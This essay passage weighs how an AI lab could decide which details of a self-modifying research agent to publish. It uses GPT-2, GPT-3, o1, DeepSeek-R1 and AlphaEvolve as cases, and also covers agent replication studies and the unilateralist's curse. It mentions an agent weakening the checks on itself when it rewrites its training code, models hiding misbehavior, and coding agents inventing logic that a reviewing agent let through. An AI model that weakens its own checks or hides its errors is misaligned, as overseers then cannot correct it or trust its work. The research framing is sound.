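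Most labs have several rivals, and a published outline would help each by a different amount. A leading company two months from the same discovery can gain at most two months. A mid-sized company that would need two years alone, but eight months with the outline, gains 16 months. A university group without enough computing power gains nothing it can use. The mid-sized company benefits most because it can use the outline and is not already close to the discovery, although the 16 months may not matter much if it is far behind on everything else.

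Getting one method seven months early is also very different from getting superintelligence seven months early. If the method made the rival's research 10% faster, using it for those seven months would put the rival about three weeks ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The gain would stop growing after the twelfth month, because the rival would have had the method by then anyway.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI alignment company Conjecture, argues that even small early gains have large consequences because progress often looks exponential. But shifting an exponential curve three weeks earlier moves every later milestone by only three weeks, even though the difference in capability between the two curves keeps growing. Conjecture's argument is stronger if the gain also speeds up later research. This is a realistic concern with a self-modifying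 system, because the rival could use its slightly better model to build the next one faster.

### What others could do with the outline

Safety researchers could also use the published design to build a small version of the lab's agent and see whether it weakens the checks on itself when it rewrites its training code. Evaluators could write tests for that behavior, and a government could ask other developers whether they use similar agents. Publishing the partial design would give all of them five months' warning before the rival had the method working, compared with one month under full release. If the lab and the rival both kept quiet, outsiders would get no warning, though a second company would not have the method for 12 months.

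The value of the warning depends on what people do with it. Suppose an evaluator needs four months to develop a reliable test. In the original example, the test is ready a month before the rival's system. If agents help the rival rebuild the method in two months, the test will be ready two months after the rival's system, unless agents also speed up the evaluator.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety is harder to measure than capability, partly because models may hide misbehavior, so automated research may improve it more slowly. The paper also notes that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology. Five or even twelve months is probably too short for a new law, but could be enough for a regulator that already has the power to ask questions.

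An author should count only the benefits that depend on publication. If evaluators already know that such agents exist, they learn little from the outline. If studying the method requires code or a large computing cluster that they lack, they have a warning they cannot act on, like the laboratories that could not test patients for the type H toxin.

The effect of publishing also depends on who reads the paper. Research into the inner workings of neural networks can make models safer, but it can also suggest ways to make them more capable. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan warn that if a paper in this field reaches a large audience of machine-learning researchers, most of its readers will care more about capability than safety.

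### What the author can know

An author who cannot settle on single numbers can use ranges. Suppose the rival would find the invented lab's method on its own in 6 to 18 months, rebuild it from the outline in 2 to 5, and rebuild it from the code in about 1. Publishing the outline could then speed the rival up by between 1 month (6 − 5) and 16 months (18 − 2). Withholding the code would delay the rival by 1 to 4 months.

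Whether to publish anything therefore depends mainly on the discovery time, which the author knows least about. But whether to release the code depends on rebuilding times, which the author can test, for instance by giving the draft to a coding agent.

The author does have some evidence about how soon others would discover the design. The lab knows how long its search took, and whether the answer was an obvious next step or an accident. Other groups' papers show how close those groups were at the time of writing. But a method that looks obvious may spread slowly. Conjecture recalls that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to reason step by step, took a few years to become widely known outside a small circle around the game *AI Dungeon*. Once it was public, labs began training models to reason this way.

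Statistics on the general pace of research could help a little. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how much less computing a model needs each year to reach a given test score, which is the kind of saving the invented lab found. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change in the pace of discovery around January 2026 and counts more efficient algorithms as discoveries. But it covers only advances in public knowledge, and the author needs to know about a rival's secret work.

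Forecasts are even less precise for the period after AI takes over AI research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that software progress would then run 2 to 32 times as fast as it did in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. A discovery that would have taken a year at the old pace would take six months at the slow end and about 11 days at the fast end.

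An average can hide the most important possibility. If the rival is equally likely to need 4 months or 20 to find the method on its own, the average is 12. If it needs 4, the outline doesn't speed it up, because rebuilding the method from the outline would take 5. If it needs 20, the outline saves it 15 months. All of the expected acceleration therefore comes from the chance that the rival was far from the discovery.

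### If someone else would publish anyway

Authors sometimes argue that their paper changes little because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. If two labs each expect the other to publish in three months, each can call its own contribution negligible, and both will publish.

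*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar problem with models whose weights anyone can download. If developers compare each new release only with the previous one, every increase in risk looks small while the total keeps growing, and nobody can take the weights back. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that AI companies have no shared baseline for measuring the extra risk of a release. Two companies could therefore publish similar designs and report very different estimates of the extra risk.

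An author could reasonably show the calculation with and without the other lab's expected publication. Including it better predicts what this one paper will change, while leaving it out better shows what would happen if every lab reasoned the same way, which matters more when the method is powerful.

Any such comparison also goes out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and available, but warns that a comparison on release day does not settle how much harm the model could do later. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging the line of research that a paper belongs to as well as the paper itself. Critics of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 objected that its text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, but within months other teams had begun to make such text easier to steer.

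### Estimates that others can challenge

Every number in these calculations is a guess, and some researchers think authors should not attempt the harder calculations. Neel Nanda, whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan included in their post, thought it worth asking whether a result would directly help someone make models more capable, but considered tracing the indirect effects "too hard and paralysing." This advice is sensible for someone starting out in interpretability, but it applies less well to a lab whose method has already cut training costs by two-thirds, because publishing it would directly help a rival.

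Paul Christiano made such an estimate for his own work. At OpenAI he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and was later used to train ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in 2023, he argued that researchers needed this basic technique before they could work on harder safety problems. In a footnote added later, he "wildly" guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. He did not consider this a major harm, partly because people were doing so little work each week in 2018 to reduce the risks. By the same reasoning, losing a week does more harm once many people are working to reduce those risks.

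In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter thought Christiano had badly underestimated the effect. The commenter argued that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that most of its success came from RLHF. Christiano found the figure implausible, but the commenter turned out to be assuming total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, a much broader definition than Christiano had in mind. He could accept an increase of 2% to 5% on that basis, and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks.

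They still disagreed about how much of the effect was due to RLHF. But they had learned from the numbers that part of the dispute was about a definition, and later evidence could bear on the rest. When Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, apparently trained without RLHF, turned out badly, the commenter cited it as a sign that the technique had mattered commercially. If Christiano had written only that his influence was small, the commenter would have had much less to argue with.

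Conjecture argued in its reply to the same post that money and prestige already encourage people to find reasons for advancing AI, so such reasons should meet a much higher standard of evidence. It added that if every safety researcher dismissed the small acceleration they caused, the total would soon be large. Christiano offered a useful check against overestimating these effects, which is that the effects people attribute to individual products and decisions cannot add up to more than the change that occurred.

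Predictions about architectures can be tested in the same way. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* looked at two papers on a new architecture and guessed that they would "probably not shorten AI timelines much," because the design seemed unlikely to become the leading one. Anyone can later check whether it did. But a run of correct guesses about minor papers is weak evidence about a major one because, as Hobbhahn and Chan point out, a few findings have most of the impact.

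Authors can also ask outsiders for estimates before they publish. METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters," people with strong forecasting records, how likely rapid acceleration would be if AI systems achieved various test results. A lab could similarly ask how soon a rival would have the method if a coding agent rebuilt it from the draft in two weeks.

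The reviewers have to examine the numbers, not just approve them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a test of this in which a cybersecurity expert received twelve probability estimates, three of them deliberately falsified along with the reasons given for them. The invented lab could do the same by changing its 12 months to 24 in one reviewer's copy. If the reviewer accepted the false figure without comment, the lab would have little reason to trust that reviewer's approval of the others.

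## Choosing which details to leave out

Ideally, an author publishing part of a design would withhold the details a skilled rival needs to build the system and publish the details a checker needs to verify the author's claims. In practice, the rival and the checker often need the same details.

### The layers of a design

The table runs from the most general information about a design to the most concrete.

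| Layer | What it gives a skilled rival | What it gives a checker | What omitting it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that it works | A reason to start looking | A statement to test | Nobody outside can prepare |
| Central idea | A plan to build from | A way to judge plausibility and try a small version | Readers have to trust the claim |
| Performance curves | A forecast of what more computing would buy | Evidence that the result is not one lucky run | Readers can't tell how far the result extends |
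| Training settings and data | Fewer failed runs | A fair repeat of the experiment | A failed repeat proves little |
| Code | Weeks or months of engineering | The exact method, including steps the text leaves vague | Checkers can't tell their own bugs from the author's errors |
| Weights | The finished model, but not the way to make it | A direct test of the reported scores | Every check needs a training run |

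Publishing performance curves can give away a discovery, even though the curves only show how results change with the size of a model or the amount of training. In 2022 DeepMind published curves showing how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. Following them cut the computing cost of matching GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, about threefold, according to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier from the same year. The invented lab is deciding whether to reveal a saving of the same size.

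Code and weights matter most to people who check a paper's results. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, Toby Shevlane compares code to a biologist's lab notebook and says that the best description of a model is the model itself. Yet researchers leave out the weights more often than anything else. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examined 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that 33% came with code, data and weights, 44% lacked the weights and 13% lacked the code.

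### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first withheld the full-sized model, the training code and the data. That August, before OpenAI released the full model, a group at Brown University published a replica. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience in language modeling had done the work. The students adapted the public code of Grover, the fake-news model, and kept most of its settings. They estimated that the computing, which Google provided, cost about $50,000.

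Withholding GPT-2's code made little difference to the students replicating the model, because similar code was already public. The training data was harder to reproduce. The students knew that OpenAI had collected web pages linked from popular Reddit posts, but the GPT-2 paper said little about how OpenAI had cleaned the pages, so the students made up their own rules. They also wrote to OpenAI several times about the model and its evaluation, without success. OpenAI later released a sample of its data, which contained much shorter documents than the students' rules had allowed.

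Researchers who tried to replicate GPT-2 without all its details built a model that predicted text about as well on most datasets, which made it good enough to use. But they couldn't confirm that it matched the original. In this case, leaving out the details hindered people who wanted to check the replication more than people who wanted a working copy.

The main complaints in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, another account of a rebuild from the same year, are about Google's AI chips and the software for running them, because the manuals did not cover many of the problems. Every newcomer faced these delays, and they did not result from anything OpenAI withheld.

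GPT-3 took longer to copy. OpenAI published its paper in May 2020, and Meta completed the first successful deliberate replication, OPT-175B, 23 months later. Cottier concluded that the cost of computing slowed other developers most, followed by the difficulty of finding skilled people. Access to ideas and data was less of an obstacle, partly because most of the ideas were public. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments. Meta spent about $6 million, largely because better chips made training cheaper.

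DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication. DeepMind and Google already had the money, staff and data. According to Rethink Priorities, they mainly lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 were so useful and would improve so predictably with size. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more than anything else to speed up the development of similar models. For the strongest rivals, the valuable information was therefore what the model could do and how performance improved with size, rather than the code. Companies are usually happy to announce both.

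Cottier guessed that without the published papers, another developer would have needed about six months to discover either a model as capable as GPT-3 or the scaling curves behind it, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. Delaying a paper is therefore an alternative to removing details from it. Cottier estimated that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine, and that both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly.

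Cottier also described a "diffusion cascade," in which datasets, smaller models and software tools help others build the large model that a lab has withheld. An author who withholds the main code but releases the tools built for the project may still give others much of the advantage the code would have given them.

### o1, DeepSeek-R1 and AlphaEvolve

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The announcement included charts of accuracy rising with more training and more time to think, but the axes didn't show how much computing was used. OpenAI thus disclosed its claim, the general idea and the shape of the curves, but not the method.

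CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, noted that OpenAI had published little about how it trained o1 and that observers suspected it had used human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also hid the model's full reasoning from users. According to *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI did this to let the model reason freely about its rules without showing users text that broke them, and to keep a competitive advantage.

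On January 20, 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI announced o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper on the method but withheld the training data and code. The paper described an early version, R1-Zero, that had learned to reason from rewards for correct answers, without human-written examples. Observers had guessed that OpenAI used such examples, but R1-Zero showed that they were unnecessary, whether or not OpenAI had used them.

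DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1, but that gap doesn't show how long OpenAI's secrecy about its method delayed DeepSeek. In February 2024, seven months before the o1 announcement, DeepSeek had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1, so it was already close. The announcement confirmed that the approach was worth a large investment and gave DeepSeek a score to aim for. OpenAI's secrecy may have delayed less advanced developers for longer, but only until DeepSeek explained a method that worked.

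Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is closer to the invented lab's agent. In AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind described in May 2025, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the models then build on the best versions. DeepMind did not release the code, but within about a week a programmer, Asankhaya Sharma, had published an open version called OpenEvolve. It came within a tenth of a percent of AlphaEvolve's result on a puzzle about packing circles into a square.

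Anyone could check some of DeepMind's claims without seeing AlphaEvolve, because the company published the mathematical results themselves, including a way to multiply certain grids of numbers in 48 steps. But DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%, the claim that mattered most for self-improvement. Nobody outside the company could check that, because the improvement was to Google's private code. A rival could copy the general method in days, but a copy such as OpenEvolve didn't help the public test this claim.

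### When AI agents do the rebuilding

These cases depended on people reading papers and writing code. Agents now do some of this work, and several 2026 studies measured how well.

Salunkhe and colleagues asked four agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 NeurIPS papers. The best agent for each group of papers reproduced 41% of those with code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights, and 15% of those without code. Missing code therefore seems to be a serious obstacle, although authors who release no code may also write vaguer papers. People can do much better than the agents did, and the researchers cite an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code.

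The agents rarely ran out of compute, and their unsuccessful attempts used an average of 29% of what the researchers had allowed. In 63 of the 400 attempts, an agent rebuilt the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Getting agents to check their results could fix that fairly easily. The researchers also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so their figures probably understate what a leading rival could do.

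Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, required agents to keep detailed records and pass automatic checks before calling a result finished. The agents worked from the text of four papers and were not allowed to use the authors' code. Over twelve attempts, they matched all 158 results they had set out to reproduce, but they had chosen those results themselves and decided what would count as a match. The papers were also years old and well known, so the models' training data may have included other people's versions of the code.

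A larger exercise had a lower success rate. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes an event where 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from another leading conference. They fully reproduced 266, about 12%. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so one agent's failure doesn't prove that a paper is wrong.

Agents have been far more successful at rebuilding finished software. In October 2026, the hobbyist website decomp.dev announced it was closing. Its members reconstructed the source code of video games from the programs that players buy, which used to take a group of volunteers years. The site's administrator said agents had made the work so easy that the community had broken down (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). Mostly working copies of Adobe's and Microsoft's office and design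 software also appeared that month.

One such project shows why the work suits agents. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Maurice Heumann, 2026) describes three months spent directing agents to rebuild a shooting game. After a month they had covered about 80% of it, and the game started and loaded its maps. The code was easy to read, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some of the game's logic and removed parts they thought unnecessary. A reviewing agent let these errors through because it believed the explanations in the other agents' comments.

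Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic test to compare each rebuilt function with the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identified the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* and reported that 83% of the functions matched the original exactly by October. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* calls the original program an "answer key" because an agent can keep trying until its version matches. It adds that many of the most impressive projects finished work that volunteers had been doing for five or six years.

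*Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that a company can no longer rely on hiding the source code of a program it distributes. In one test of reverse engineering, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 88% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. But an AI lab that describes its training method in a paper has not given readers a binary to reverse-engineer. Even if it releases a trained model, the weights don't contain the program that trained them.

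The numbers in a paper can also be used to check a reconstruction, though they are a weaker check than the original code. When the agents in RECLAIM succeeded without that code, they had usually compared a rebuilt part with a figure in the paper before using much compute on it. Precise intermediate results help both a rival's agents and a checker find mistakes, so an author who rounds or removes them will slow down both.

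Agents are also reducing the shortage of skilled people, which Cottier identified as the second-largest obstacle. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that its Mythos model had got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help, according to a transcript by Willison (2026). Adding a new type of chip had previously taken dozens of engineers months of work. The frustrations described in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* would probably not delay a well-equipped rival for long today.

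Anthropic briefly tried to withhold this kind of help from competitors. In June 2026 it announced that its Fable 5 model would become less useful for requests about building leading language models, without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic withdrew the policy. The restriction would have had limited reach, since three of the four agents in RECLAIM ran on models with downloadable weights.

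### Copying a model from its outputs

A rival can sometimes copy an ability without any description of how it arose. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the stronger model is public, the developer can collect enough outputs by asking it questions.

For a developer with a small model, R1's outputs were more useful than the method used to train R1. DeepSeek's R1 paper compared the two approaches on the same small model. When the company applied reinforcement learning directly, the model solved 47% of the problems on a mathematics competition test. When the company used distillation, training the model on text that R1 had produced, it solved 73%.

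A model can learn much more from another model's worked solution than from a bare answer, which helps explain why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning. Willison interpreted the company's remark about competitive advantage this way. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 also covered attempts at distillation, and users could see when these safeguards applied, unlike the limits on helping competitors.

But distillation copies a model's abilities without showing how its developer made it. Suppose the invented lab used its cheaper method to train a public chatbot. A rival could train a similar chatbot on its answers, but couldn't learn from them how to train the next model for a third of the cost. If the lab kept its self-modifying agent internal, the rival would have no outputs to copy. Distillation therefore weakens the case for withholding a public model's weights more than the case for withholding a training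 method.

### Announcing an effect without its cause

Companies also announce improvements without explaining them. In the same November presentation to investors, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company's advantage in computing came partly from discovering "compute multipliers." With a multiplier of 4, a model that would have needed 100 units of computing needs only 25. The invented lab, which cut its training cost to a third, has found a multiplier of 3.

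Brown said that these discoveries build on one another. If a lab has multipliers of 3 and 4 that don't save the same computing twice, it can do the work of 12 units of computing with one. Brown expected Claude eventually to find multipliers entirely by itself, which would make them accumulate faster. Anthropic told investors that it expects a form of self-improvement and described its commercial value, but didn't describe any of the techniques.

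This gave competitors almost nothing, because every leading developer already looks for such savings. It also gave checkers very little, because the 4 was an illustration and, in the passages Willison transcribed, Brown did not say how many multipliers the company had found or how large they were.

A specific figure can mislead without its context. A method may save two-thirds of the computing compared with an old training program but only a tenth compared with a good one. It may also work on small models and fail on large ones. Readers can check a claimed saving only if the lab states the baseline, the model sizes it tried and the test score it held constant. The lab can give these details without explaining how the method works, although a rival could use them to judge whether the method is worth pursuing.

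### A test for each omission

For each detail, the author can ask whether leaving it out would slow a rival more than it would hinder a reader trying to check the work. The rival to consider is a developer with enough money and computing power to use the design.

For the invented lab, the checker is a university group that wants to confirm the saving and find out whether the agent weakens the checks on itself when it rewrites its training code. The rival still needs 12 months to find the method without help, 5 with an outline and 1 with all the details. The other figures in this table are new and also invented. Each row assumes that everything above it is public.

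| Detail | Delay to the rival if omitted | Delay to the checker if omitted |
|---|---|---|
| News of the saving | 2 months | No check possible |
| Outline of the method | 5 months | No check possible |
| Savings at several model sizes | None | 4 months |
| The agent's program and settings | 3 months | 6 months |
| The edits the agent made | 1 month | None |
| Weights of a model it trained | None | 2 months |

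The first two rows are about whether to publish at all. Once the lab has decided to publish the outline, including the savings at different model sizes is an easy choice. The rival would quickly learn them from its own experiments, but the university can't afford to train the large models needed to measure them. Leaving out the list of edits is also an easy choice. The checker wants to know how the agent behaves and can learn that by watching it make new edits, without seeing the ones that saved the most computing.

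The agent's program is the hardest item to decide on. Leaving it out slows the rival by three months but the checker by six, so withholding it from everyone fails the test. But publishing it would give a working self-modifying system to anyone who could run it. The lab could avoid most of this problem by leaving the program out of the paper and giving the university private access to it.

Giving the checker the weights doesn't shorten the lab's lead time, but the weights could help people who want to misuse the model and can't train their own. The lab has to judge that danger separately, as it would for any other model.

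The lab can also test its guesses about the rival by giving ten agents a draft that includes the settings and ten a draft that doesn't, then comparing how many succeed. If both groups do equally well, leaving out the settings will not hold back a rival with similar agents. An attempt in RECLAIM cost about $12 on average, so twenty attempts at a similarly small experiment would cost around $240.

The lab should repeat the exercise just before it publishes, because better agents may have shortened the rival's delay. The university may still need six months without the program, especially if it can't afford the same agents.

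## Deciding who makes the decision

The hypothetical lab now has a list of details to withhold and an estimate of each omission's drawbacks. Withholding them will achieve little if another group finds the same method and publishes it in full. People inside the lab may also disagree about the list, since the researcher wants credit for the discovery and the manager wants to keep the lab's lead.

### The unilateralist's curse

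Suppose five groups have found the same result, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group thinks about this honestly but has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. The chance that all five decide correctly is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or about 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one group publishes, and one is enough. If each of N groups has a chance p of making the mistake, then

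*chance that someone publishes = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

With ten groups, the chance is 65%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. In its model, every group wants what is best for everyone and is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. But a pessimistic group can't stop the others, so the most optimistic group decides for all of them. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

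One of their examples is the design of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, people believed that only four governments knew how it worked, and all four kept it secret. Then staff at a magazine, the *Progressive*, pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they thought secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite. Bostrom and colleagues don't say that publishing was a mistake, but one magazine that disagreed with the secrecy was able to end it without the governments' agreement.

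The 41% depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same forecast, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of publication would be only 10%. AI labs read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so the true figure for five labs is probably between the two. Shared mistakes also make it less useful to ask the other groups' opinions.

Groups that publish partial designs may each withhold something different. One lab might describe its settings but omit the code, while another releases code for a similar method with little explanation. A rival can read both, so only the details that every group withholds stay secret.

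### Remedies and the opposite problem

The groups could share their evidence and try to agree. But they may not know who the others are, and a lab that asks around has already revealed that the method works.

A group can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if nobody else publishes, and others who have the same result but stay silent probably think it is dangerous. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post, calculates how much this reasoning helps. In its example, 15 researchers each have a 75% chance of correctly judging whether a paper is harmful, and harmful and beneficial papers are equally common. If everyone follows their own judgment, a harmful paper is almost certain to come out.

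If they all take the others' silence into account, those who think the paper is safe should each publish at random, with a probability of only about 15%. (If they never published, their silence would not be evidence about the paper.) Under the post's formulas, the chance that a harmful paper comes out falls to about 43%, but a beneficial paper now stays unpublished about 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time for either kind of paper.

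A vote would also work well in the five-group example, wrongly approving publication less than 1% of the time. Even letting one arbitrary group decide for everyone would reduce the risk from 41% to 10%. Groups that can't hold a vote can try to imagine how one would go.

It is less clear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who thought the project was a bad idea and never developed the ability. With an AI design, that would exclude labs that had avoided self-modifying agents as too dangerous, as well as everyone else affected by the result.

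The same arithmetic applies when any one group can block something useful. If five labs must all agree before they publish a shared safety test, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the test has a 41% chance of never appearing. The United Nations Security Council has this problem because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, and so does a lab that lets any single reviewer reject a paper.

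Deferring to the group can also silence people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues accept that more deference could make things worse where people already face strong pressure to conform. AI companies have a commercial reason to keep good methods secret, so the curse is probably a greater danger among academics and independent researchers, whose careers depend on publishing.

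### Four possible decision-makers

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations: two for researchers, two for research leaders, and two for conferences and journals. The table lists them alongside the strengths and weaknesses of each possible decision-maker.

| Who decides | Main strength | Main weakness | Recommendations from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author | Knows the work best | Wants credit and may not foresee its effects on society | Report the contribution and motive, likely consequences and computing used; make discussing consequences normal |
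| The lab's internal review | Sees the whole design before anything leaves the lab | May have money at stake | Review consequences early; praise researchers who identify harms |
| A conference or journal | Doesn't work for the lab | Often sees the paper after it is online | Judge how well authors discuss consequences; set up a separate review of risk |
| An independent committee | Can examine withheld material without profiting from it | Needs willing experts and a willing lab | None of the six |

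Under the recommendations, authors whose papers contribute more should think more about the risks. An author making a small improvement could cite an earlier discussion of the risks, but an author announcing a breakthrough should write a new one. Partnership on AI lists a radical departure from common architectures among the signs that a paper needs extra scrutiny. But it warns that authors might play down their contribution to avoid the extra work.

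Reporting how much computing a new design used helps reviewers judge who could copy the system, but rivals can also learn from it what copying would cost. The invented lab could give reviewers the exact figure and readers a rough one.

### Review inside the lab

Most researchers supported some form of review even before ChatGPT. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 59% agreed that research institutions should review work that might do harm before publishing it. The question described review as a serious discussion of the ethics of publication, so a respondent could agree without wanting anyone to have the power to block a paper.

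Many of the surveyed researchers' answers are also consistent with partial publication. Most (84%) said authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Just 17% of the researchers contacted took part, and opinions may have changed since.

An internal review can catch problems while they are still easy to fix. If the invented lab had discussed publication when it started work on its agent, it could have designed a small version for outsiders to study. Partnership on AI recommends early discussion partly because it leaves fewer papers for conferences to withhold. Elsewhere, the organization warns that researchers may avoid a slow review, and suggests quickly clearing low-risk work so that reviewers can concentrate on the rest.

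Google DeepMind's review shows how commercial interests can enter the process. Citing seven current and former scientists, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had tightened its rules on publishing (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing (quoted in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing its paper on the Transformer today.

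The most troubling allegation was that the company held back papers showing that Google's own models performed worse and papers exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* attributes this allegation to researchers. A company could have a good reason to delay a paper about a rival's security flaw until the rival had fixed it. But users learn a lot from a poor test score, and competitors learn little from it about how to build a model, so a review concerned only with safety would rarely stop its publication.

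According to the joshuaberkowitz.us blog post *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind defended the new process by saying that it tells researchers early what they can publish and saves them wasted effort. The company also said it still published hundreds of papers a year, but a lab could publish hundreds of harmless papers while suppressing the few that matter most.

Internal reviewers also need enough independence to disagree with the business. In August 2026, Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported that Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs department. Critics feared the team would lose access and independence. A Google spokesperson said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, according to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026).

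Researchers who think a review has gone wrong may be unable to say so. In November 2026, DeepMind employees were contesting contracts that banned them for life from criticizing the company. Google said it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had changed the contracts of new hires, but staff wanted the old agreements changed too, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Even an unenforced ban makes internal review harder to trust, because outsiders can't tell whether silence means agreement.

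### Conferences and journals

In 2020, the NeurIPS conference began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. Zhang and colleagues report that it rejected four papers that year on ethical grounds after consulting ethics advisers. For 2021, it introduced a checklist covering reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. Because the requirements changed two years in a row, authors should read the current year's rules before they decide what to leave out. Partnership on AI describes the risk that a team withholds its training data for safety and then has its paper rejected by a conference that requires all data to be public.

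Partnership on AI recommends separating two judgments. The ordinary reviewers would assess how thoroughly a paper discusses possible harms. A separate group with wider expertise would then consider whether a flagged paper was too dangerous to publish in full, and could ask for redactions, a staged release or restricted access to the code. The ordinary reviewers would not penalize authors for describing a serious danger, because that would encourage authors to leave such dangers out.

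A conference can control what it prints but not what authors have already posted online. Authors can also submit a rejected paper elsewhere, which brings back the unilateralist's curse, because the most permissive journal decides whether the paper is published. In 2018 a journal published a method for making horsepox, although many microbiologists feared that it could help someone recreate smallpox. After two earlier papers raised fears about bioweapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen for such work and seek outside advice. Such an agreement works better than one strict journal acting alone, but it can't cover what a company posts on its own blog.

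### A committee with outside members

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) contains the most detailed procedure for deciding what to withhold. The procedure is part of a proposed code for AI safety research, under which researchers must share their evidence unless a committee approves an exception.

The smallest committee has three people: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who had no part in the study, and an outside expert in the field. A company can replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the relevant knowledge is proprietary, but it still needs a named external reviewer if the paper claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe or deception. For claims used to justify releasing a system or making policy, Navaie requires a permanent body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve research on human subjects.

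For each restriction, the committee completes and signs a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how likely the harm is and how bad it would be
- whether redaction, combining the data or limiting access would reduce the risk
- which of the code's levels of disclosure applies
- when, or under what conditions, the committee will reconsider

Any missing part is a reason to reject the restriction. A public log then records the kinds of material withheld (but not the material itself), the disclosure level, the date for reconsideration and the names of the members who signed.

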